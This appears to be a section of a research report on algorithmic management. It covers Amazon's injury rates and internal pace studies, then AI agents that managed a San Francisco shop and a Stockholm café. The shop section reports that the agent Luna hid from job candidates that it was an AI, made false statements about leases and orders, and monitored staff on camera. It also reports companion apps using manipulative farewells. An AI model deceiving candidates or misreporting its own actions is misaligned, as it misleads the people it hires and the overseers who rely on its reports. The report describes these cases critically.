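These answers show which tools people work under but don't measure the tools' effects on them. The figure for game elements also includes ratings, which a translator might see as an ordinary reference from a client. Among workers aged 50 to 65, 49 percent faced leaderboards, compared with 70 percent of younger workers. Eurofound suggests that older workers use their experience to find less controlling platforms. If so, a survey of workers who stay on platforms with leaderboards will understate how many people dislike leaderboards.

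### How satisfied workers can also be harmed

High satisfaction and widespread harm can exist in the same workforce, and often the same worker is both satisfied and harmed. If 70 of 100 drivers said they were satisfied (an invented figure) and 51 feared deactivation, as in Texas, at least 21 would be both satisfied and afraid. A driver who likes the work may fear deactivation more, because she has more to lose.

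The questions also measure different things. Workers who say they are satisfied are usually comparing the job with their alternatives, as Cameron found among drivers, and thinking of an ordinary week. Injuries and deactivations happen only occasionally, so a driver can enjoy flexible hours for two years and then suddenly lose her account.

Many platform workers have poor alternatives. Among Eurofound's respondents who did only platform work, 32 percent were homemakers with caring duties, 20 percent were students and 16 percent were unemployed. Lyft told Human Rights Watch that its work fits around commitments in ways that nine-to-five jobs do not, and for a parent at home that may well be true. That flexibility would explain why she is content to drive, but it would not make her any safer on the road. Low satisfaction would not prove that the software caused harm either, since it could come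 from the pay.

### What managers and employees report

Managers also report both benefits and harms. In the survey of managers described in OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 60 percent said the software improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those whose firms used it reported at least one problem. Twenty-eight percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27 percent could not follow the software's logic, and 27 percent said it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. The full study, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), adds that managers often thought the tools made their own jobs more satisfying.

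Germany's labour ministry supports the OECD programme behind the survey. Managers have some reason to present their firms favourably, which makes the 27 percent who worry about health more striking. But they were judging tools ranging from shift-scheduling programs to leaderboards, so their worries cannot be traced to any one tool.

The European Commission's survey of employees suggests that the harm depends heavily on where the software is used. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) used the survey and found links to lost autonomy and more intense work almost exclusively in central and eastern Europe. In western EU countries, job quality was generally no worse. They attribute the difference to labour market institutions, though the two regions also differ in the kinds of jobs people do. Using the same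 survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani found that conditions tend to be worse where several forms of algorithmic management are combined than where only one is used.

Norway has strong labour institutions, but in a Norwegian survey, workers with more algorithmic management still reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. Hilde Nagell, who wrote up the survey for FEPS, a think tank allied with Europe's social democrats, found that conditions at the individual workplace mattered a great deal.

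### Amazon's injury rate

American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid or that leads to time off or restricted duties. To compare workplaces of different sizes, officials multiply the number of cases by 200,000 and divide by the total hours worked. A hundred people who work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours, so the result is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. If a warehouse's staff work 2.4 million hours and have 78 recordable injuries, the rate is 78 × 200,000 ÷ 2,400,000, or 6.5. Dividing by hours instead of headcount stops a site with many part-timers from looking safer than it is.

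The latest comparison with other companies, covering 2024, is the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025). The center, a coalition of unions, analyzed data that Amazon gave the federal safety regulator and put the company's overall injury rate at 6.0 per 100 workers. In Amazon's warehouses, the rate was 66 percent higher than in other companies' warehouses. Serious injuries, which keep people off work or on lighter duties, were about twice as common, at 5.9 per 100 workers against 3.0. Amazon has since reported that its global rate improved by 14 percent in 2025 and by 43 percent over six years, but a worldwide figure can't be compared with the American industry's rate.

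The choice of starting year and comparison group makes a large difference. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee under Bernie Sanders, gives these rates:

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
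| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

In its reply to the committee, Amazon says its American injury rate fell by 28 percent from 2019 to 2023. That is correct, but the rate was unusually high in 2019, 24 percent above its 2017 level. Measured from 2017, it fell by about 10 percent, and it hardly improved between 2020 and 2023.

Amazon says it compares itself with large warehouses because the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average. The committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have 1,000 or more workers, and that Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of all workers in warehouses that size, so the comparison group is mostly Amazon itself. The average injury rate for warehouses of all sizes in 2023 was 4.8. The committee found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of non-Amazon warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

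The committee's argument is stronger, but its figures are hard to reconcile. If Amazon's large warehouses had the company's average injury rate of 6.54, the other fifth of workers in the large-warehouse group would need a rate of only about 1 to bring the group's average down to 5.4. Either Amazon's large warehouses are safer than its small ones, or the two government datasets behind the table don't match. The gap between Amazon and the rest of the industry is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

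The committee suspects that Amazon's on-site clinics delay outside treatment, which would keep some injuries out of the count. Amazon denies this and says the regulator found only small clerical errors in its records.

### What Amazon's own studies found about pace

A high injury rate doesn't show that speed causes the injuries. The committee's most important evidence on that question comes from Amazon's internal studies, although Amazon handed over only 285 documents. The committee also relied on 135 interviews with workers who responded to its appeal. Amazon notes that it employs more than 800,000 people in the United States, but the small share interviewed is a less serious limitation than the fact that these workers volunteered.

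In early 2020 injuries at Amazon's warehouses unexpectedly fell 40 percent below their 2019 level, and the company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team studied 28 weeks of records on about 423,000 employees. At the start of the pandemic Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team concluded that both changes reduced injuries. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after her first write-up for slowness. The team asked to keep the pause in discipline, but Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not harm productivity or delivery times.

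A pandemic is a poor experiment because so much else changed at the same time. In the finding about write-ups, the write-ups may not have caused the injuries recorded after them, since a sore shoulder can slow a worker down and get her written up before it is recorded as an injury.

When the Soteria team later proposed a 10-to-15-second pause before robots brought each new set of shelves, Amazon had a second team, Core AI, check the analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. People who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100, and the team suggested that slower workers were more "frail". But it acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time, so some people may have been slow because they were already hurt. One Pennsylvania worker told the committee that a shoulder injury had cut his rate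 from 212 picks an hour to 55. Workers slowed by injury can make speed look safer than it is in Core AI's data, and they can also make discipline look more dangerous than it is in Soteria's. Core AI also had no data on targets, so it could not test whether high targets made people rush.

In a 2021 trial at one Washington warehouse, strains and similar injuries fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job. Their average rate dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but it ended higher than it began. The trial lasted only three months and covered one site, so the fall in injuries could be partly luck. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent.

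Another team, Project Elderwand, calculated that pickers should handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their backs, but pickers averaged 2,398. The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of strains and similar injuries by 19.1 percent. The limit would reduce picks by the same percentage, so the team may have assumed that risk is proportional to picks. The team also estimated that each extra 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent, which implies a reduction of only about 3 to 4 percent. Amazon says a pilot of enforced breaks was ineffective. But its own witness said the software could not enforce the limit, and the team had warned that the pilot would be too small to measure injuries, so the limit remains untested.

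Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says it never used the study. It also cites a Washington state judge who, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. The ruling, which stood on appeal, seriously weakens the claim that pace causes the injuries, but failing to prove a hazard in court does not prove that the pace is safe. Amazon's argument that injuries fell while deliveries got faster is weaker. The company itself attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, not to pushing people harder, so they show little about what happens when people work faster.

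### The games and the next target

The committee also obtained an unpublished figure on Amazon's workstation games. A low-level manager showed committee staff an auditing system that required her to check that the games screen was on and not frozen. According to the system, workers who use the games "see a 20% increase in productivity over time" compared with those who don't. Because workers choose whether to play, the figure may overstate the games' effect.

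Amazon replied that the games are not intended to speed anyone up. The auditing system makes that hard to accept. One worker told the committee that the games could break up the monotony but had also taken a serious toll on her body. Amazon's required pace for picking or packing may have contributed to that harm, and injury records don't show who was playing.

In the same reply, Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site "is actually accomplishing in any given week", adjusted for things like the season. The company offers this as reassurance that its targets are achievable. It also means that workers who speed up while playing the games could raise the target for colleagues who leave the games off.

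## Case reports: AI agents that hire, schedule and instruct people

Amazon's scanners and Uber's app each do part of a manager's job, using methods that engineers chose in advance. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, put AI agents in charge of a shop and a café, where they recruit, schedule, instruct and evaluate staff. The agents run on language models, so they can do all this in ordinary conversation by email, text or phone. Both businesses are experiments, and most of the public evidence about them comes from Andon Labs or from reporters who interviewed its founders.

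The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, began with a vending machine at the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic says the agent that ran it found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, but missed many lucrative opportunities. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that a year later Petersson doubted people could run the machine much better. He found the shop and the café messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

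### Luna's shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit, though the founders did not expect the store to be lucrative (SFist, 2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna runs the shop, Andon Market, through security cameras, email, a phone line and the credit card. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

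*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, describes how Luna divided decisions with the lab. Luna had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell local art and changed the staff schedule, all without a human's approval. When the checkout software broke, Luna turned to "the Board", its name for the people it could ask for help. The post is a language model's account of its own independence, written to answer sceptics on an internet forum. The dismissal later in the year involved far more human direction than the post suggests.

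Luna posted job advertisements and interviewed applicants by phone. Andon Labs' launch post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, reports that Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt the chances of hiring them. This is the clearest case of hidden steering in Luna's record. Luna withheld the fact that the boss would be software because it might have changed candidates' minds about taking the job. That was manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition, even if the job turned out to be pleasant.

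Other early mistakes look more like incompetence. Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about signing leases and ordering products, and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. This entry is from a database of AI incidents. AI writes the database's summaries from press coverage, and the OECD does not present them as its official view.

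Luna also used the cameras to watch staff. After footage showed an employee checking a phone during a slow hour, Luna updated the employee handbook, according to Success, a business magazine. Few human shop owners would have time to look through the recordings, but an AI manager can easily review every hour of every shift. It can therefore bring something like the warehouse's "time off task" tracking to jobs that involve no scanning.

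Success also reports that Luna set pay for female employees $2 an hour below that of a man it had hired, or about $4,000 less over a year of full-time work. No other account of the shop mentions the gap. Different duties might explain it, since one employee, Felix Johnson, had the title of store lead, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). A pay gap in a shop with three or four workers can't establish that Luna favours men, but an employer with thousands of AI-set salaries could check for a pattern.

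### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The lab believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. But software at Uber and in Amazon's warehouses had been ending people's access to work for years. The claim therefore holds only for an agent that weighs a case in words, as a manager would.

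TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarises an article in The Decoder that gives the fullest account of how the decision came about. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna had written a handbook that set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. At the rate this worker was late, they would have reached three late arrivals after about four shifts. But Luna lost track of the handbook and recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Those it let pass apparently included some that seriously affected the business. On one shift the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The worker had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

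A language model can only work from a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that runs for months has to store notes and find them again when they matter. A rule it does not look up has no effect. Luna followed direct instructions well but was poor at bringing up old information unprompted, which the lab considers typical of current agents.

The lab eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit" (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Luna found the rules and proposed a verbal warning. The researchers then pointed out that the worker had already been through several formal conversations and received a written warning. Luna went through the whole history only after this reminder, and then recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at the lab reviewed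 the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a human should deliver the news in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

Humans chose when to hold the review, suggested what to consider, and objected when the first answer was mild. A junior manager whose superiors did that would probably conclude that they wanted the employee gone. The lab may only have been supplying facts that Luna had missed, and the recommendation fits either explanation. Luna's ordering and scheduling were at the high level of automation on Wood's scale, but the dismissal was closer to the conditional level because it depended on people stepping in.

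Accounts differ on how lenient Luna had been before this. Stan writes that for months it issued progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training. But an earlier report from the lab found that Luna and the agent running the café had between them approved all 26 requests for leave and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna may have changed its approach between the two reports, or the lab and the journalists may have counted different things as warnings.

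Petersson said a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner, but keeping the job longer under Luna isn't the same as being treated fairly. Someone who is late a dozen times and hears "no worries" has good reason to believe that lateness doesn't matter. Yet the rule could come back into force whenever somebody told Luna to look for it. Couriers on platforms also have to guess at the rules, though the platform's operator usually knows them.

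### What other models would have done

After the dismissal, the lab gave the same case to seven language models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did. The lab also tested the older GPT-4o after someone on social media predicted that it would not fire the worker. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 percent of runs. This is consistent with users' frequent criticism that GPT-4o flattered them and agreed too readily, but it does not show that those tendencies caused the result.

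Three runs are weak evidence about any one model. A model that would recommend dismissal 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of doing so in all three runs, and one that would recommend it 30 percent of the time has about one chance in three of never doing so. The trend across models is more informative than any single model's score. The replays test only what a model concludes when asked to review an employee. Luna's main failure was not starting the review, and a model that always recommends dismissal when asked might be just as slow to start a review unprompted.

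The search for a replacement is better evidence that the models were not simply becoming stricter. One applicant had several warning signs, including many short jobs, but the models recommended hiring the person in all 21 replays, treating the job changes as broad experience. When the lab reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, the models decided in 18 of the 21 runs that someone should check references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway. It again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The lab then required at least one confirmed reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

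In both cases the agent's judgement followed whatever it had most recently been told to consider, so an operator can easily steer it. A company could make the agent a harsher manager by giving it a standing instruction to review everyone's attendance on Fridays, without needing a new model. Staff would see the agent's manner change but would not see the instruction.

Reports disagree about which model was used. SFist and Stan name Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The lab may have switched models during the experiment. If it did, the contrast between the lenient months and the dismissal may partly reflect that switch, and the staff who dealt with "Luna" throughout might not have known about it.

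### What the staff say

An employee who had worked part-time at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him. He had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with, and he worried more that Luna had not made the shop profitable.

Other employees disliked the arrangement itself. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, drawing on a report in TIME, reports that workers called having an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that one of them stayed because he needed a job. A researcher who saw only that he turned up and followed the software's instructions might conclude that he consented, which is the problem Minotakis raised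 about gig workers.

The descriptions of the shop job as easy and as repellent can both be true, because how hard Luna made people work is a separate matter from what it is like to answer to a machine. Both descriptions come from a handful of people whom the lab pays and who knew that journalists were interested in the shop. The reports contain no interview with the dismissed worker.

Luna was lenient about more than lateness. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that it granted days off even when that meant closing the shop, and offered to lend an employee money. The offer resembled what a kind manager would write, but an employee who owes money to her manager is less free to refuse a shift or quit. Luna also approved a schedule of seven working days in a row, which may have broken California labour law. When a manager agrees to almost everything, it can be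 hard to tell leniency from carelessness, and a worker who asks for too many shifts may need a manager who will refuse some of them.

By August the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200. Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management and lack of business sense. But five months' rent at $7,500 a month would account for $37,500 of the $38,800 loss, if it came out of the same budget. Luna had also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers to sell and kept restocking products that nobody bought. Lateness probably did little damage by comparison. A visitor in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

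### The café in Stockholm

The lab's second business with human staff, Andon Café, opened in a residential district of Stockholm in mid-April. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, manages the café, and baristas make and serve the coffee. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. It also directed other agents that handled purchasing and messages.

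Mona's mistakes mostly involved physical things. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's description of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases where customers could see them and called the shelf the "Hall of Shame".

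No Amazon picker could display her scanner's errors in the entrance hall. The baristas could laugh at their manager because it had little power over them and could not see what they saw. They could also correct it, which is an advantage of a manager that converses. A packer whose conveyor has stopped has to find a human who will change the record, whereas a barista can tell Mona that the oven is wrong for eggs, and Mona can take that into account. But Mona may not remember the correction next month, given what happened to Luna's handbook.

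By May the café had taken in just over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) and The Hustle. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café had drawn the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities and had passed their inspection. This is some evidence that an AI manager can meet strict rules on working conditions, but an inspection of a small café is weak evidence of how an agent would treat staff if it were under pressure to cut costs.

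Lichtenberg also describes a trial in which about 25 journalists and editors sent requests to another of the lab's agents before a conference. When dozens of requests arrived at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Petersson said that it was very good at a single task but could become overwhelmed by many in parallel. In a shop, such an error means a missing item. If the same agent recorded workers' hours, it would report false hours as confidently as correct ones, and a worker could lose pay as a result.

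### Why these managers did not push

Luna was told to make a profit and could watch, message and schedule its staff, but it did not press them to work harder. Uber and DiDi, with much the same aim, have pressed their drivers a great deal. This is partly because the systems' behavior was shaped in different ways. DiDi's data scientists used drivers' responses to hundreds of contests to look for designs that would raise revenue. Luna had a few employees and a general instruction, and nobody adjusted its messages based on how much work they produced. It wrote to staff in the agreeable manner that language models learn in training, and it did not keep track of any losses from agreeing with them.

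Andon Labs also removed the strongest means of pressure by formally employing the staff and guaranteeing their pay, and it says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. A ride-hail driver who ignores a quest loses money she may need for rent, whereas a shop attendant who ignored Luna would, at worst, have started a process that humans had to approve. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when an AI manager controls their income, or how the manager behaves when its results depend on their obedience.

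Petersson does not expect the leniency to last. He told reporters that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that humans may not want to live in a world where such models can fire people. His replays modestly support this prediction, since the stronger models were more likely to dismiss, but consistently applying a written rule to someone who was late for three-quarters of their shifts is hardly ruthless. A model that recommended dismissing a punctual worker because sales were down would be more worrying, and the lab has not reported testing that.

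He also has a business to promote. Y Combinator's recruitment page, *Andon Labs*, describes the company's product as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. That seems too harsh, because the lab has published failures that a pure advertisement would leave out, including the concealment from applicants and its own part in the dismissal. But the lab chose which episodes to write up, and it offers to make AI bosses safe, so a warning that they will soon be formidable also promotes its business.

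### Tasks that software posts

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. Workers create profiles listing their skills, city and hourly rate. An agent connects through a software interface and either searches the profiles and contacts someone, or posts a task with a fixed payment and waits for applicants. The site can hold the money until the worker sends evidence, such as a photograph, that the task is done. Typical tasks are ones software cannot do, such as collecting a parcel or looking at a building.

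Hundreds of thousands of people registered within weeks, far more than there were tasks for. Registering takes a few minutes and shows only curiosity or hope, so the number of profiles is a poor measure of how many people AI agents employ. If 100 people want each $20 task, an agent doesn't need badges or prompts to get it done, and unsuccessful applicants are paid nothing for their time, like drivers waiting for a request.

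Researchers examined 303 postings on the site, which exists for AI agents to hire people, and traced 99 of them, or 32.7 percent, to software connections. This is the best available figure for how much of the hiring agents do. It may be too high, because a person may have told an agent exactly what to post, or too low, because it misses any postings that agents made by filling in a web form as a person would.

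Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire on the site and earned nothing in two days. One agent hired him to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office, a job that turned out to be publicity for a start-up. When he did not go, the agent messaged him repeatedly to ask whether he had. Luna, which also runs on a language model, let 11 late arrivals pass without a note, so the technology evidently does not determine how persistently an agent follows up with workers. Whoever sets up an agent decides how often it follows up, and an agent with one open task and a timer will keep asking.

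### Appeals that can answer back

Uber sent drivers who tried to log off the same short message, changing only a number. An AI manager could write a new message for each worker and reply to her objections. Suppose a driver has told her app's assistant that her daughter's birthday is on Saturday. When she tries to stop on Thursday night, the assistant could remind her of the present she wanted to buy and tell her how many trips would cover it. If she said she was tired, it could suggest a short break and then two easy fares. It could do this without saying anything false. Current models are capable of all of this, though no one has reported Luna or Mona doing anything like it.

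Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, already do something similar. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye. Five of the six apps studied responded with emotional pressure more than a third of the time. A reply might make the user feel guilty for leaving, hint at something she would miss, or ignore her goodbye. The sixth app never did this, so using a language model does not make the behaviour unavoidable.

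De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments in which about 3,300 American adults chatted with an AI companion and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. The manipulative farewells increased people's activity after they said goodbye by as much as 14 times. This amounted to only a few more messages, because most people leave after a neutral farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the manipulative farewells made them more likely to say they would give up the app.

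A tired driver gives up more by staying than someone at home who types two more lines, so the effect on her might be much smaller. But she has more reason to stay if she thinks the software asking her to will also decide who gets the good shifts. The experiments included no such pressure. They do suggest why an operator might hesitate, since a farewell message that keeps a worker on for ten more minutes tonight could lead her to quit next month. Ride-hail companies may worry less about this than companies that run companion apps, because they already replace most of their drivers every year.

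Trials have tested whether personal information about people helps a model persuade them. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or the model. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the debates with a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from personal information in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British participants. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to fill its answers with facts, made more difference. The more persuasive versions also made more false claims.

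The larger study deserves more weight. It suggests that the danger of an AI manager may come less from its access to personal facts, such as a daughter's birthday, than from its ability to produce a dozen plausible reasons to keep driving, some of them wrong. But both trials measured opinions on public questions just after a conversation. Deciding whether to work another hour is different, because the worker can judge her own tiredness better than any model can, while the operator has better information about what the next hour will pay. Personal facts might also have more effect when they concern her rent and habits rather than her age and politics.

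In both of Andon's businesses, people seem mostly to have influenced the agents, rather than the reverse. The agents granted leave when staff asked for it and told staff who explained their lateness that it was fine. When Wall Street Journal journalists tested one of the lab's vending machines, they talked the agent into giving away its whole stock. An agent that gives in so easily would be of little use to an operator who wanted staff to work longer hours, and an operator who fixed this weakness would also remove much of what made Luna an easy boss.

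## How to detect steering by an AI manager

Staff can read an AI manager's messages but not its instructions, so detecting steering takes evidence that no single worker has. The methods researchers have used to study apps and warehouses suggest five tests. This report proposes combining them, which no published audit of an AI manager appears to have tried.

| Test | Data needed | Who holds the data | How the operator could explain a positive result |
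|---|---|---|---|
| Exit: record what the software says and offers when a worker refuses or stops | Messages and offers before and after | Workers and the operator | The message was useful information |
| Paired offers: compare the terms for one task across workers | Simultaneous offers to several people | The operator, or workers who pool their screens | The tasks only looked the same |
| Objective: find out what the operator selected the feature to achieve | Instructions, training rewards, results of past trials | The operator | The measure was one of many |
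| Disclosure: tell a random group of workers the purpose | What they do afterwards | The operator, or a union that informs its members | The notice itself put people off |
| Withdrawal: switch the feature off for a random group | Hours, hourly earnings, injuries, regret | The operator, except for regret | The trial was too short or unusual |

An inspector can apply Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation with three tests. The objective test checks whether an influence is deliberate, the disclosure test checks whether it depends on being hidden, and the withdrawal test checks whether it changes what people do. Workers can run the exit and paired-offer tests without the company's help, and a suspicious result gives a regulator a reason to ask for the other tests.

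### When a worker refuses or stops

De Freitas and colleagues used an exit test to study companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a randomly chosen goodbye. The researchers recorded the companion's reply.

Someone testing a driver's assistant could do the same after two hours of work and after ten, on busy nights and slow ones, and record any new bonus along with the wording of each reply. One reply that mentions an unfinished quest proves little, because the bonus is real money and the driver may want the reminder. Comparing the replies with what drivers earned in the next hour reveals more. If the assistant urges drivers to stay as often before low-paying hours as before high-paying ones, the operator will struggle to defend the messages as useful information.

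The test has to cover more than goodbyes. In three sets of chatbot conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in only 12 to 23 percent of conversations, though they did so in more than half of the longest ones. Drivers are probably even less likely to say goodbye to an app, so a tester should also tap the log-off button, let offers expire and leave messages unanswered.

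Couriers for DoorDash, an American delivery company, have tried something similar with pay. *Algorithms and worker power*, a post on the blog Pluralistic, describes their #DeclineNow movement, in which they refuse every job below a set payment and expect the software to raise the offer until somebody accepts. If a refused order comes back with a higher offer, the company was willing to pay more than it first offered. But the offer may simply rise for every courier while the order waits.

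A group of couriers could test whether the software learns from each worker's refusals. For one week, a randomly chosen half would refuse every job under $7 while the others worked as usual. In the second week, everyone would follow the same rule for accepting jobs and compare their offers. The refusers would lose income in the first week and perhaps status in the app, so somebody would have to compensate them.

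Kala (2025), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, gives a reason to run such an experiment. After Uber moved to algorithmic pay in 2022, drivers' average earnings per trip fell, and they fell further for drivers who rarely refused a trip. Kala interprets this to mean that the algorithm learned from these drivers' past choices how little they would accept. In the British records, by contrast, the drivers whose pay rose had accepted slightly more of their offers.

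Earnings alone can't show whether pay is personalised, because choosy drivers skip the bad trips. Suppose Uber offers two drivers the same three trips, at $6, $10 and $14. One accepts them all and averages $10, while the other refuses the $6 trip and averages $12. Drawing lots avoids this problem if the couriers compare all the offers they received, including those they refused.

### Whether two workers get the same offer

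In the simplest paired test, drivers sit together and compare the offers they get for the same ride. Gardner, in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*, reports on one that the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union ran in West Hollywood. In about 45 minutes, 46 Uber rides reached more than one of the seven drivers, and on 29 of them the offers differed, by 12 cents on average. Lyft's offers differed on 31 of 32 shared rides, by an average of $1.54. San Francisco Public Press reports that drivers running similar experiments of their own also found different offers for the same ride.

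Comparing phones side by side rules out some innocent explanations for a difference in fares. Uber says its fares can depend on the time to the pickup and on demand at the destination, but those hardly vary between phones on one table. Other explanations remain, such as the drivers' status tiers or a price change in the time between one phone's offer and the next.

The size of the gap is also a poor measure of personalised pay. Uber's gap was 7 cents when two drivers saw different offers and 15 cents when more than three did. But the gap between the highest and lowest offers grows as more drivers are compared, even if the offers vary at random. Comparing about five drivers instead of two would roughly double the gap.

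The evidence would be stronger if the same person kept getting the lower offer. If two drivers' offers differed on 29 trips and chance decided who got less, one driver or the other would get the lower offer on at least 21 of them only about once in 40 such tests. Testers should therefore record which driver got each offer as well as the size of the gap.

Most workers can't spend an afternoon around a table, so auditors usually have to compare different trips from ordinary shifts, and that takes far more data. Suppose an auditor suspects that one group gets offers 5 percent lower than another, and that offers within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 30 percent of the mean. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, known as 80 percent power, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of offers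 needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 5)² ≈ 565.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80 percent power. Because the formula squares the ratio of spread to gap, small gaps require very large samples. Detecting a gap of 12 cents on a $15 offer, or 0.8 percent, would take about 22,000 offers per group this way. Pairing helps because it removes the differences between trips. If the differences between two workers' offers for the same trip have a standard deviation of 10 percent, about 32 pairs are enough to detect a 5 percent gap.

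The figure of 565 is also valid only if the offers are independent. Offers to one driver resemble one another because she works in the same places at the same times. If each driver supplies 20 offers and the correlation among them is 0.1, the auditor needs 2.9 times as many offers, or about 1,640 from 82 drivers in each group.

### How companies answer paired tests

Companies are likely to respond to tests of how they treat workers much as they have responded to tests of how they treat customers. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft prices in March and April 2026, generally within six minutes of one another. On the 30 routes they checked remotely, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4 percent. Uber replied that trips requested at different moments are not the same trip. Lyft argued that dozens of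 people checking one route could have raised the price.

Both objections are reasonable in principle, but volunteers often saw identical prices, which would be unlikely if prices fluctuated constantly. On one Atlanta route, 37 people recorded Lyft's price within the same minute, and the starting fares fell mainly into two groups, at about $12.93 and $14.99. A test on drivers could address both objections by including pairs with similar work histories and pairs with very different ones. Market fluctuations affect both kinds of pair, so they can't explain a consistently larger gap between drivers with different histories.

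A company may also admit that the offers differ but deny that they are personal. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 shoppers in four cities added the same groceries to their Instacart baskets at the same time, and 74 percent of the items had more than one price. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random and had not used personal information, as Fortune (2025) reports, and it stopped supporting such price tests that month. Repeating the test with the same shoppers would help check that account. But lasting differences between shoppers would not prove that the company used their data, because it could have randomly assigned each shopper to a high-price or low-price group and kept her there.

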